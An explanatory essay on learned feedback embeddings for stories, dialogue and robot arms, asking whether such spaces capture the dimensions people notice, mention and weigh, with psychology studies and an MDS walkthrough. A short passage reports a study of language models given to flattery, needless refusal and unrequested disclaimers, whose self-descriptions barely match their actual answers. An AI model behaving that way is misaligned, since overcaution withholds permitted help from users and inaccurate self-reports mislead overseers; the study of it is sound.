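# Testing whether learned feedback embeddings capture the dimensions people judge behavior on

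## What is a learned feedback embedding?

A feedback embedding is a learned map that places behaviors, and the comments people make on them, as points in one shared space. A behavior may be a robot's motion, a passage of a story or an assistant's answer. A comment, or critique, says in ordinary language what is good or bad about the behavior, or what should change. Because both are in the same space, a program can measure how well a comment fits a behavior, or search for a behavior that addresses the comment. Researchers have built such spaces for fiction, spoken dialogue and robot arms.

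People judge behavior in more than one respect, such as how quick and how careful a motion is, or how polite and how accurate an answer is. Each respect in which behaviors differ by degree is a dimension, which papers on reward learning usually call a feature. If the embedding space lacks a dimension, comments about that dimension can't be matched to behaviors, so we need to test directly whether a given space contains the dimensions people judge on. The tests published with early feedback embeddings instead measured how well comments and behaviors matched, mostly using comments the designers had written themselves.

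### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding turns an item into a list of numbers. With two numbers per item, each item can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the geometry is the same. The program that produces the list is called an encoder and is normally a neural network. Nobody decides beforehand what any of the numbers should mean.

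Many of these systems compare two items by the angle between their lists. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two lists u and v (multiply them entry by entry, then add up) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and have cosine 1. The lists (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at a right angle and have cosine 0. Two lists that point in opposite directions have cosine −1. If the encoder scales every list to length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

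Contrastive training decides where the points go. It needs a large collection of matching pairs, such as passages with the critiques that reviewers wrote for them, and no other labels. At each step the computer takes a batch of n pairs, embeds everything, and fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every behavior to every comment. Matching pairs lie on the diagonal. Training adjusts the encoders so that the diagonal entries rise and the others fall. For behavior i, with s(i, j) its similarity to comment j and t a scaling factor called the temperature, the loss is

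−log [ exp(t·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(t·s(i, j)) ]

The fraction is the true partner's share of the total. In a batch of three pairs with t = 5, if a behavior has similarity 0.8 to its own comment and 0.1 to each of the other two, its partner's share is 0.94 and the loss is 0.06. If all three similarities are equal, the share is one third and the loss is 1.10. The same loss is also calculated for each comment over all behaviors, and the two losses are averaged.

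The method became widely known through CLIP, a 2021 model that pairs images with captions. Qian and Skantze (2024), in *Joint Learning of Context and Feedback Embeddings in Spoken Dialogue*, applied it to telephone calls, pairing four seconds of speech with the short response ("uh-huh", "wow") that came next. They then had people and the model pick the true response out of four. When all four responses served the same conversational function and only audio was available, people were right 30.9% of the time and the model 30.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Yet the model's cosine similarities correlated only modestly with people's ratings of how well each response fitted (r = 0.23). Noise in the ratings lowers such a correlation, so this result doesn't prove that the embedding space is faulty. Still, a model can match people's accuracy at picking the true response while rating the options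 rather differently from them.

### CARP: stories and critiques

In *Cut the CARP*, Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) applied CLIP's design to fiction. Their model, CARP (Contrastive Authoring and Reviewing Pairing), has one text encoder for story passages and another for critiques, in place of CLIP's image and text encoders. It was trained on 1,378,696 passage-critique pairs from more than 80,000 unpublished stories, with each critique attached to the passage that prompted it.

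Reviewers often quote the sentence they are criticizing, so a model could match a critique to its passage from the quotation alone. To remove this shortcut, the team masked any sequence of four or more words that a critique shared with its passage. They also replaced characters' names with generic ones, both to prevent matching by name and to protect the writers. They discarded about 75,000 pairs in which one of the texts was shorter than eight characters (such as "lol" or "good"), and cut the remaining passages at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Both encoders started from RoBERTa, an existing language model, and each produced a list of 2,048 numbers. Each training batch held 2,048 pairs.

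On 1,000 held-out pairs, the largest version, with 715 million parameters, picked the correct match 17.6% of the time. Chance would be 0.1% if each choice ranged over all 1,000. Accuracy near 100% is unrealistic because a remark like "this drags" fits many passages. This also makes the result hard to interpret, since a miss may mean that the critique was generic or that the embedding space doesn't represent what the critique was about.

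The main test compared CARP with human readers. The team wrote nine short reviews:

- This kind of drags on.
- This is a bit too short.
- This is too cheery.
- This is really depressing.
- This is really exciting.
- This is boring.
- This ending leaves things too open.
- This ending feels abrupt.
- Could use more visual imagery.

They collected seven short stories from colleagues and recruited 200 participants, each of whom read three stories and chose the reviews that applied, 3.2 on average. For each story, they turned the votes into a distribution over the nine reviews and compared it with a second distribution, made from CARP's cosine similarities averaged over four paraphrases of each review. In some cases, the largest CARP model's distribution had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the human distribution. CARP also did better than three baselines built on GPT-J, a general language model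 with 6 billion parameters.

That is a respectable result, but neither distribution contains negative numbers, so their cosine cannot fall below zero. A uniform guess over all nine reviews would still score 0.33 against readers who unanimously picked one. The choice of reviews matters more here. They cover length and pace, mood, excitement, endings and imagery, but none mentions dialogue, so a version of CARP that captured nothing about dialogue could have gotten the same score.

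Reviewers do mention humor. *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022), which used CARP as a reward for story generation, sorted CARP's critique embeddings into 91 clusters, though about half of the critiques fell into none. Most clusters corresponded to a recognizable property of stories, including character dialogue and humor. So the critique side of the space separates remarks about humor from remarks about imagery. This doesn't show that the passage side puts funny passages near the remarks about humor, and the nine reviews could not have settled that, since humor is not on the list either.

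### Yang and colleagues: robot motions and "move faster"

Each critique in CARP is paired with one passage, but much feedback is comparative. "Move faster", for example, describes the change from one motion to another. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) builds such comparisons into the geometry of its embedding space. The behaviors are trajectories, which are recorded sequences of a robot's states and actions. Each training example consists of two trajectories, A and B, and a comment c that describes how B differs from A. The comment doesn't express a preference, so "move faster" is correct whenever B is faster, even if every user would like the robot to slow down.

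Write φ(A) and φ(B) for the embeddings of the trajectories and ψ(c) for the embedding of the comment. The alignment loss is

L = −log σ( ψ(c) · (φ(B) − φ(A)) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the arrow from A to B points the same way as the comment. At a right angle the dot product is 0 and the loss 0.69. A second term in the training objective keeps trajectory embeddings within length 1 and comment embeddings close to length 1, so the dot product can hardly exceed 2, where the loss is 0.13; at −2 it is 2.13. The contrast comes from the data, in which pairs where the robot speeds up carry one sort of comment and pairs where it slows down carry the opposite sort. For the comments the team used T5, a pretrained language model. They first trained only the trajectory encoder and then tuned the two together.

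A space of this kind permits simple arithmetic. If a user watches trajectory A and remarks "move farther from the stove", the point φ(A) + ψ(c) is where an improved trajectory ought to lie. Yang and colleagues used this "trajectory plus comment" update in two ways:

1. To improve a motion, the program searches a stored set for the trajectory whose difference from the present one agrees best with the comment, shows it to the user, and repeats.
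2. To learn what the user wants, the program treats φ(A) + ψ(c) as an imaginary trajectory that the user prefers to A. It trains a reward model, a function that scores behavior by how much the user is expected to like it, to rank the imaginary trajectory above A. It also ranks it above the points that other comments would have led to, on the reasoning that the user could have said anything and chose to mention the stove.

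The basic test of the space is how often ψ(c) · (φ(B) − φ(A)) is positive on held-out trajectories and comments. Guessing gives about 50%. The score was 84.9% in Robosuite, a simulator in which an arm lifts a cube beside a bottle, and 82.9% in Meta-World, where an arm presses a button. When T5 was left untuned, the scores dropped to 76.3% and 73.4%.

The comments in this test, however, all concern a short list of features. For Robosuite, the team chose five: the gripper's height, its speed, its distance from the bottle, its distance from the cube, and how well it lifts the cube. For Meta-World, they chose height, speed and distance from the button. They wrote a handful of sentences for each feature, used GPT-3.5 to expand these into 629 variants for Robosuite and 660 for Meta-World, and divided the variants among training, validation and test sets. The held-out sentences therefore describe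 the same features in new wording. The trajectories came from robot policies the team had trained to pursue random mixtures of these features, and the simulated users who later gave feedback had preferences over only these features. As Yang and colleagues point out, their architecture needs no hand-designed features, but the evaluation did, so a dimension outside the list could not affect the score.

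Real people might have brought up something new. In a study with ten users, a robot arm had to take a spoon from a wall hook without passing over a pan on a stove. Users typed comments in one condition and chose between two trajectories in the other. The comment method scored 23.9% higher on average across the questionnaire items, and answering each query took 11.3% less time, including typing. Nine of the ten users found the comment method time-efficient, compared with one for pairwise choice, but eight found pairwise choice convenient, compared with six for comments.

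The study is a weak test for missing dimensions because its instructions pointed users to the same three features that were behind the training comments for this robot. The written instructions gave a successful pick-up and avoiding the pan as goals, and speed as something users could adjust. The sample comments in the instructions covered the same three features. When users corrected a poor trajectory step by step, the distribution of the number of rounds they needed to be satisfied had two peaks. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 32 stored trajectories did not include what some users wanted. Users who cared about something missing from the embedding space could also have needed extra rounds, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

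### Later systems

Work since these two systems has gone in two directions. One keeps the shared space. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2024 method so that the program selects which trajectory to show next. In simulation, it keeps the same hand-made features and reports the same two accuracies.

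*LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human commentator with a vision-language model (a model that accepts images as well as text). After every attempt by a simulated robot arm, the model uses sampled frames to write a brief diagnosis of what went wrong. Training aligns the diagnosis with the robot's camera images in one space, and the robot then earns extra reward for moving toward the feedback. The average success rate was 70.4% on ten Meta-World tasks with random goals, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method. On four tasks with a simulated Fetch robot, it was 51.7%, compared with 44.2%. The diagnoses have to follow a fixed taxonomy of errors, and free-form diagnoses lowered success from 98.9% to 78.9% on a set of six tasks. But the taxonomy also means that someone again decided in advance which faults a comment could describe.

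Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask users to choose between two trajectories and give a reason. Suppose a user always picks the large red box over the small blue one. The choices alone do not show whether size or color matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" does. The method splits each trajectory embedding into a part along the embedding of the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to account for the choice. This helps when color and size no longer go together at test time, but only if the trajectory embedding captures size.

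Other researchers have moved from a shared space to explicit criteria. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let annotators name their own axes of comparison and trained a reward model that takes the name of the axis as an input. Annotators used 41 different labels across 295 pairs of trajectories for a single task, moving toast to a plate with a spatula. Some of these labels are probably synonyms, as the team's own example of "speed", "fast" and "efficient" suggests, but 41 is still far more than the three features that Yang and colleagues used for their spoon. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot with a written list of features, which a language model extends, broadens or prunes when a user objects to something. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes an attempt to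 learn reusable criteria from experts' margin comments on documents.

### Eight motions with a mug

An invented example shows the problem with the tests. A robot carries a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. It moves slowly or fast, passes near the laptop or far from it, and holds the mug level or tilted, which gives eight possible motions. Suppose an embedding trained in the same way as Yang and colleagues' has two directions, one for speed and one for distance from the laptop, but none for tilt, as can happen when the training comments seldom mention tilt. Let the first coordinate be −1 for slow and +1 for fast, and the second −1 for near and +1 for far.

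| Motion | Speed | Laptop | Mug | Point in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | far | level | (−1, +1) |
| 2 | slow | far | tilted | (−1, +1) |
| 3 | slow | near | level | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | slow | near | tilted | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | fast | far | level | (+1, +1) |
| 6 | fast | far | tilted | (+1, +1) |
| 7 | fast | near | level | (+1, −1) |
| 8 | fast | near | tilted | (+1, −1) |

The eight motions occupy only four points. Motions 7 and 8 share a point, although most people would object to a tilted mug passing close to a laptop.

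The embedding can score 100% on the accuracy test even though it omits tilt, provided the designers' list contains only speed and distance. Eight motions form 28 pairs, of which 16 differ in speed and 16 in distance (some differ in both). The comment "move faster" has the embedding (1, 0), and for every pair that goes from slow to fast the dot product is 2, which is positive. The same holds for "move farther from the laptop", so the embedding gets all 32 items right.

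Suppose instead that the designers did think of tilt. Sixteen pairs differ in tilt, and the matching comment for a step from tilted to level is "keep the mug level". The language encoder must place that comment somewhere in the plane, perhaps close to "move slower". Wherever it lands, the arrows from tilted to level motions point in its direction exactly as often as against it, because tilted and level motions occupy the same four points. Counting ties as half, the embedding gets 8 of the 16 right, as expected from random guessing. Over all three subjects, the total is 40 out of 48, or 83.3%.

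Yang and colleagues reported an average of 82.9% for Meta-World, which also has three features: height, speed and distance. The average doesn't show whether their embedding lacked one of these features or made errors evenly across all three. A separate score for each feature would distinguish the two cases, but only for features already listed.

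## Which dimensions do people judge behavior on?

To score an embedding one dimension at a time, researchers need a list of the dimensions that matter to people. Different ways of compiling the list give different results, because a dimension can matter in three senses:

- People *notice* a dimension when it changes which behaviors seem alike to them.
- They *say* it when it appears in their critiques.
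- They *weigh* it when it changes their verdict, meaning which behavior they choose or how highly they rate it.

People often notice a dimension, comment on it and weigh it in their judgment all at once. Someone who dislikes a tilted coffee mug sees the tilt, complains about it and picks the level motion. But each can also happen without the other two. Suppose the robot sometimes carries the mug past a lamp on the left and sometimes on the right. People who sort recordings of these motions into piles may well sort them by side, though nobody would comment on the side or care about it (noticing only). If users have to type a remark after every motion, they may keep writing "nice and smooth" even when all the motions are equally smooth (saying only). If the robot sometimes pauses for a fifth of a second before it grips the mug, users may rate those motions slightly lower without sorting by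 the pause or mentioning it (weighing only).

The reasons people give for a judgment can differ from what influenced it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and gave reasons such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

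It is harder to show that people notice dimensions they can't describe. In *Action similarity judgment based on kinematic primitives* (2020), Nair, Hemeren and colleagues showed twelve people kitchen actions, such as grating a carrot or beating eggs, reduced to six moving dots on an arm and hand. Participants chose which of two actions matched a third and were right about 93% of the time. They did equally well when the display was inverted, which suggests that they were matching patterns of movement rather than recognizing the actions. Few people could put such a pattern into words, but the researchers didn't ask these participants to try.

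### Impressions of people

Psychologists have studied the dimensions of judgment for longest in research on how people form impressions of others. In 1946 Solomon Asch showed that calling someone "warm" or "cold" changes how generous the person seems but not how strong. However, Connor (2024) points out that Asch used intuition to choose both the traits he varied and the traits he measured, so he could not rule out that other dimensions were equally important.

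Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968), in *A Multidimensional Approach to the Structure of Personality Impressions*, derived the dimensions from people's judgments instead of choosing them in advance. They had students sort about sixty trait words into piles, putting words together if the traits tended to occur in the same person. They used the piles to calculate how far apart any two traits were, then mapped the traits by those distances. The map had two main directions, which they called social good–bad (for example, from "unsociable" to "helpful") and intellectual good–bad (from "foolish" to "intelligent"). According to the In-Mind magazine article *Social Judgment*, these correspond to what psychologists now call warmth and competence.

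Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that warmth and competence are universal dimensions because people meeting a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well and whether they can act on their intentions. Koch, Smith and colleagues, in *Four Facets of Social Evaluation*, divide warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. They validated a measure of these four facets in five studies with 7,972 participants. The distinction could matter for an AI assistant because a friendly answer that misleads the user scores high on friendliness and low on morality, and an embedding with a single direction for warmth could not represent both.

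Rosenberg's students, though, sorted trait words without observing anyone's behavior. Their piles show which traits people expect to find together, but not whether people use the same dimensions to judge what someone is doing.

### Actions

In *Perceiving actions before they happen*, Thornton and Tamir (2020) use six dimensions of actions, which they had derived from large collections of text and then checked against people's judgments. The dimensions are abstraction ("govern" versus "peel"), creation versus crime, tradition versus innovation, relevance to food, animacy ("floss" versus "extract"), and spiritualism, which runs from work to worship. Thornton and Tamir could partly infer an action's position on these dimensions from the brain activity of 17 people watching a television drama. Since the viewers had no task except to watch, this is evidence that people notice these dimensions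 without being asked to.

The six dimensions describe what kind of action someone is performing. All eight mug motions from the earlier example are carrying actions, so they would have roughly the same position on all six.

In *Social-affective features drive human representations of observed actions*, Dima, Tomita and colleagues (2022) tested which of 17 features accounted for how people arranged three-second videos of everyday activities, such as cooking, reading and fighting, by similarity. In one experiment, 300 people each arranged 30 of 152 videos on a screen, putting similar ones close together. In another, 53 people arranged all 65 videos from a second set. The participants chose their own criteria. Four of the features were social or emotional: the number of people shown, and how social, pleasant and intense the event was. In the first experiment, these four on their own explained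 more than twice as much of the arrangements as either the visual features or the features of the action itself. In the second, they explained six times as much. Pleasantness and intensity contributed most.

A list of physical features may miss what people notice about a robot's motion. An engineer can calculate height, speed and distance, the features Yang and colleagues used for their robot arms, from a trajectory, but a user may mainly notice that a motion looks alarming. Speed and distance probably contribute to that impression, but perhaps neither captures it alone. However, people in the experiments agreed only weakly with one another. The rank correlation between one person's arrangement and the average of the others was 0.13 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, so "what people notice" is an average over quite different arrangements.

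Dima and colleagues could find only features they had thought to test. Two later studies instead extracted dimensions directly from similarity judgments: Dima, Hebart and Isik (2023), in *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, and Bockes, Hebart and Lingnau (2025), in *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*. In *Four fundamental dimensions underlie the perception of human actions*, Vinton, Preston and colleagues (2023) asked 106 people to write down whatever came to mind as they watched videos of actions, then condensed the 13,539 words into 23 scales, such as "weak–powerful" and "hesitant–fluent". Another 230 people then rated a new set of actions, each using one scale.

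| Study | Material | Task | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | some 60 trait words | sorting into piles | 2: social and intellectual good–bad |
| Thornton and Tamir | verbs | text analysis, then ratings | 6, including food, creation and tradition |
| Dima, Hebart and Isik | two sets of everyday videos | judging similarity | 9 to 10, including food, work and home life |
| Bockes and colleagues | 768 one-second videos of 256 kinds of action | 6,036 people picked the odd one out of three | 28, including sport, craft, food and vehicles |
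| Vinton and colleagues | 240 actions performed by a computer-generated figure | free description, then ratings | 4: feeble–formidable, unfriendly–friendly, unplanned–planned, and movement toward or away from the body |

The number of dimensions ranges from 2 to 28 across studies, partly because of choices in the analysis. Bockes and colleagues' figure, for example, depends on a setting that penalizes additional dimensions. The material matters more, because a dimension can emerge only if the material varies on it. Bockes and colleagues' videos ranged from slicing to sailing, so people could tell them apart by topic. Vinton and colleagues removed all objects and scenery, leaving raters little but the body and its movement to judge, so neither food nor vehicles could emerge as a dimension.

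None of these lists would be enough for the mug. Vinton and colleagues' feeble–formidable dimension includes speed, so it would separate the fast motions from the slow ones. But every list omits distance from the laptop, because the other studies had no reason to include a laptop. General findings can suggest candidate dimensions, such as how alarming or hesitant a motion looks, but researchers still have to study how people judge the behaviors the embedding is meant for.

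Lists of dimensions also differ when the material stays the same and the task changes. In *The cognitive structure underlying the organization of observed actions*, Kabulska and Lingnau (2022) found 11 categories, including locomotion, communication and aggressive actions, when people arranged 100 actions by similarity. When people listed features of actions in words, the result was 59 features. The two counts aren't directly comparable because a category is not a dimension, but people evidently mention many things that they don't use to group actions.

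Some of the things viewers mention may not be visible to others. Two of Vinton and colleagues' 23 scales, "breaking–making" and "removing–adding", came from the viewers' own descriptions, but the team dropped both because raters agreed so poorly on them. The missing objects may explain this, since it's hard to see whether a figure is making or breaking something when its hands are empty.

### Robots and AI assistants

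Researchers usually measure people's impressions of robots with questionnaires. The Godspeed scales cover anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. The Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) covers warmth, competence and discomfort. People also judge one another on warmth and competence. But Carpinella and colleagues, who developed RoSAS, found no discomfort dimension in how people perceive one another, as Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) note in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*.

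Lockwood and colleagues' results show how easily a model can miss a dimension of this kind. Twenty-five older adults each talked with a social robot and rated the conversation, and five language models estimated those ratings from the transcripts. For enjoyment, the models' estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, meaning how little the conversation had felt strange, the correlations ran from −0.44 to −0.67, so the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to conversations that people had found stranger. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that the models mistook engagement for comfort. The sample is small, but all five models erred in the same direction. In systems such as LAGEA, a model writes the comments in place of a person, so an embedding could match the comments perfectly and still get comfort backward.

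The questionnaires are also a limited source of dimensions because respondents rate only the qualities on the form, and they usually rate the robot as a whole after an interaction. Researchers can't tell from a low score for perceived safety whether the robot moved too fast, came too close or held the mug at an angle.

There is less evidence about AI assistants. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits such as flattery, needless refusal and unrequested disclaimers, and had 25 language models answer each item 30 times. Factor analysis, which groups items whose answers rise and fall together, produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. These factors come from the models' self-descriptions, so Contreras tested whether they also describe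 behavior by having 151 people rate a sample of the models' actual answers on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the self-descriptions and these ratings was just 0.09.

The human ratings are more useful here. They were most reliable for guardedness, which suggests that people perceive stable differences in how cautious assistants are. But the raters scored five statements that Contreras supplied, and might have named other qualities if they had chosen their own. They also did not say whether they liked caution, so the ratings do not show how much it affects people's judgments of an assistant. People's recorded choices between assistants' answers are better evidence of that.

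### Why stated reasons can mislead

People often say in critiques what they liked and why, but they can be wrong about which dimensions they weighed. The stockings experiment suggests this, and another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson shows it for judgments of behavior. In *The Halo Effect* (1977), 118 students watched an interview with a lecturer who spoke with a Belgian accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half coldly. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. Yet students denied that their liking for him had influenced these ratings. Some who saw the cold version instead believed that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less.

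If a feedback embedding were trained on these students' critiques, the training data would pair "His accent is irritating" with recordings of the cold lecturer and "charming accent" with recordings of the warm one. Contrastive training would place each remark near the matching recordings, and held-out remarks would match held-out recordings well. But the direction that appears to represent accent would really represent warmth. Using the embedding to improve the lecture might then lead to a friendlier manner in response to a complaint about pronunciation. That change could please the students, but the dimension's label would mislead anyone who relied on it.

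Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, disputed how widely Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion applies, because participants in many of these experiments saw only one condition. A student who saw only the cold lecturer couldn't know how the same accent would have sounded from the warm one, whereas the experimenters could compare the groups. This objection matters for comparative feedback because users see both motions before commenting, so they can better tell what makes the difference.

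Newell and Shanks (2014) also questioned the interpretation of the stockings study in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*. Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and preferred whichever seemed best at the end. If so, they chose on apparent quality, and position only influenced which pair seemed best, so their denials would have been correct. Even then, a researcher who took their comments at face value would have wrongly concluded that the stockings differed in knit.

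The timing of the report also matters. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they do a task, but are less accurate when they have to explain themselves afterward. On this view, "it's getting too close to the laptop", typed while the arm is moving, deserves more trust than a reason someone gives for a choice made a minute ago.

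The replies support treating critiques as good evidence of what people have in mind but weaker evidence of what caused their verdict. This affects methods such as Hwang and colleagues', which use people's stated reasons to decide which part of a trajectory should explain a choice, because people can sincerely cite the wrong dimension. To establish that people weigh a dimension, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same and see whether the verdict changes.

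### How the question changes the weights

Even a well-designed experiment of that kind only shows which dimensions people use when asked in one particular way. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people how much they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). Among people who saw only one, those who saw the intact dictionary offered more ($24 against $20). Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect on their offer unless they have another to compare it with. They can see that a torn cover is a defect without comparing it to anything.

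The same reversal could easily occur with robots. Whether a mug passes 15 or 25 centimeters from a laptop may be obvious when people see the two motions side by side and hard to judge when they see only one. Pairwise choices, a common source of training data, would then give distance more weight than it has for an owner who watches one motion at a time. People can judge a jerky stop, like the torn cover, without a comparison. Neither format gives the "true" weight, so it makes sense to use the one closer to how people will encounter the robot.

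Similarity judgments depend on context too. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, which drew attention to political systems and led people to group Austria with Sweden. Including Norway drew attention to geography instead, so people grouped Sweden with Norway.

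In an odd-one-out task, the third item supplies this context. If all three motions with the mug are fast, speed can't influence the choice, and people will choose by distance or tilt instead. Bockes and colleagues showed each video in many different trios so that many dimensions had a chance to matter. Researchers can also set the criterion outright. Han, Chauhan and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision*, had people arrange one set of 90 videos by the purpose of the actions and by their social content, and arrange still frames by the people, objects and scenes in them. They treated the results as five separate models of the same videos. An embedding might agree closely with one of these models and poorly with another.

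### Which sense does a test measure?

A single embedding can score very differently on what people notice, what they say and what they weigh. The embedding from the mug example has directions for speed and distance from the laptop but none for tilt. Suppose a test uses 100 comments, of which 98 concern speed or distance and only two concern tilt, because users rarely mention it. The embedding gets the 98 right and one of the other two by guessing, so it scores 99% on what people say.

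Suppose that the same users always choose a level mug over a tilted one, and consider speed and distance only when the two motions have the same tilt. Of the 28 pairs of motions, 12 have the same tilt, and a reward model built on the embedding can get all of these right. On the other 16, which differ in tilt, it does no better than guessing and gets 8 right. Its score for what people weigh is 20 out of 28, or 71%.

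A test of which differences people notice would also expose the missing tilt, because people would see a difference between motions 7 and 8, which the embedding maps to the same point. But it would penalize an embedding for ignoring whether the robot passed the lamp on the left or the right. If users don't care about the side, that omission doesn't harm a reward model, though it would matter once someone typed "go around the other side".

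A dimension that decides a side-by-side choice may matter little when people see one behavior at a time. Researchers who report that an embedding contains the "human" dimensions should therefore state whether people grouped the behaviors, commented on them or chose between them, along with the wording of the question and what else people could see when they answered.

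## How do similarity judgments reveal these dimensions?

People who notice that a mug is tilted will usually judge a tilted motion and a level one to be less alike, whether or not they mention the tilt. Researchers can therefore find the dimensions people notice in a set of behaviors without naming any beforehand, by asking only how alike the behaviors are. They then look for a space in which the distances between behaviors match these judgments, and work out what its directions represent.

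### Collecting the judgments

The most direct method is to show people two items and ask them to rate their similarity, for example from 1 (very dissimilar) to 9 (very similar). The number of ratings needed grows quickly, because n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In *Processing bimodal stimuli*, five people rated 30 stimuli that varied in color and orientation. Each person rated every pair in both orders, which took 870 ratings per person. A set of 360 rock pictures forms 64,620 pairs, even if each pair is shown in only one order. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) used a benchmark in which most of these pairs had only one or two human ratings. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another's 9.

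Triplet judgments do not require a rating scale. A participant sees three items and picks the odd one out, which shows that the other two seemed the most alike. But the number of possible triplets for n items, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, grows even faster than the number of pairs.

| Items | Pairs | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mug motions | 28 | 56 |
| 45 objects | 990 | 14,190 |
| 360 rock pictures | 64,620 | 7.7 million |
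| 768 action videos | 294,528 | 75.2 million |
| 1,854 objects | 1.7 million | 1.06 billion |

With 45 objects, researchers can still cover every triplet. *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations* split all 14,190 triplets into 43 groups of 330 and gave each participant one group. With larger sets, researchers take a sample. Bockes and colleagues collected 1.25 million choices for their action videos, covering 1.6% of the possible triplets. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) collected 4.70 million choices about 1,854 objects, or 0.4% of the possible triplets. Such a small sample can be enough if a modest number of dimensions accounts for the answers, because each object then needs only a few numbers to describe it, and it appears in thousands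 of the sampled triplets.

A third method is to let people arrange items on a screen by similarity, as Dima and colleagues did with their videos. One arrangement of 16 items yields 120 distances. Hout, Goldinger and Brady (2014), in *MM-MDS*, used this method for 240 categories of objects with 16 or 17 pictures each. Because a screen is flat, a single arrangement can show only two dimensions. The eight mug motions differ in three respects, like the corners of a box, so nobody can lay them out on a screen without distorting some of the distances. Participants can get around this by arranging several subsets in turn, as they did in *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, until the arrangements reach a set level of consistency. If one subset contains only fast motions, for instance, people can use the whole screen to show how the motions differ in distance and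 tilt.

All three methods lead to a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different each pair of items is. For triplets, researchers can count how often people kept a pair together. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) estimate a pair's similarity as (c + 1)/(m + 2), where m is the number of triplets that contained the pair and c is the number in which people kept it together. A pair kept together in six of eight triplets gets 0.7. The added 1 and 2 keep estimates for pairs with few observations away from 0 and 1.

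### From judgments to a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) turns such a table into a map. This is like reconstructing a map of a county from the distances between its towns, except that nobody knows beforehand how many dimensions the map needs.

Suppose people judge the eight mug motions, and the squared dissimilarity of two motions is the sum of 1 if they differ in speed, 1 if they differ in distance from the laptop, and 0.5 if they differ in tilt. Motions 7 and 8 differ only in tilt, so their dissimilarity is √0.5, or 0.71. Motions 1 and 8 differ in all three respects and have a dissimilarity of √2.5, or 1.58. Classical MDS, as Groenen and Borg (2013) describe it in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, recovers the three dimensions from these numbers alone:

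1. Square the dissimilarities. The row for motion 1 becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5.
2. Double-center the table. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply the result by −½. All of these means are 1.25 here, so the row for motion 1 becomes 0.625, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125, 0.125, −0.125, −0.375, −0.625.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the new table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. The factor by which it grows is its eigenvalue.

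The second step works because the squared distance between two points x and y equals |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. Centering removes the terms that depend on only one point, and multiplying by −½ turns the remaining −2x·y into the dot product x·y, measured from the center of the map. The coordinates can then be calculated from the table of dot products.

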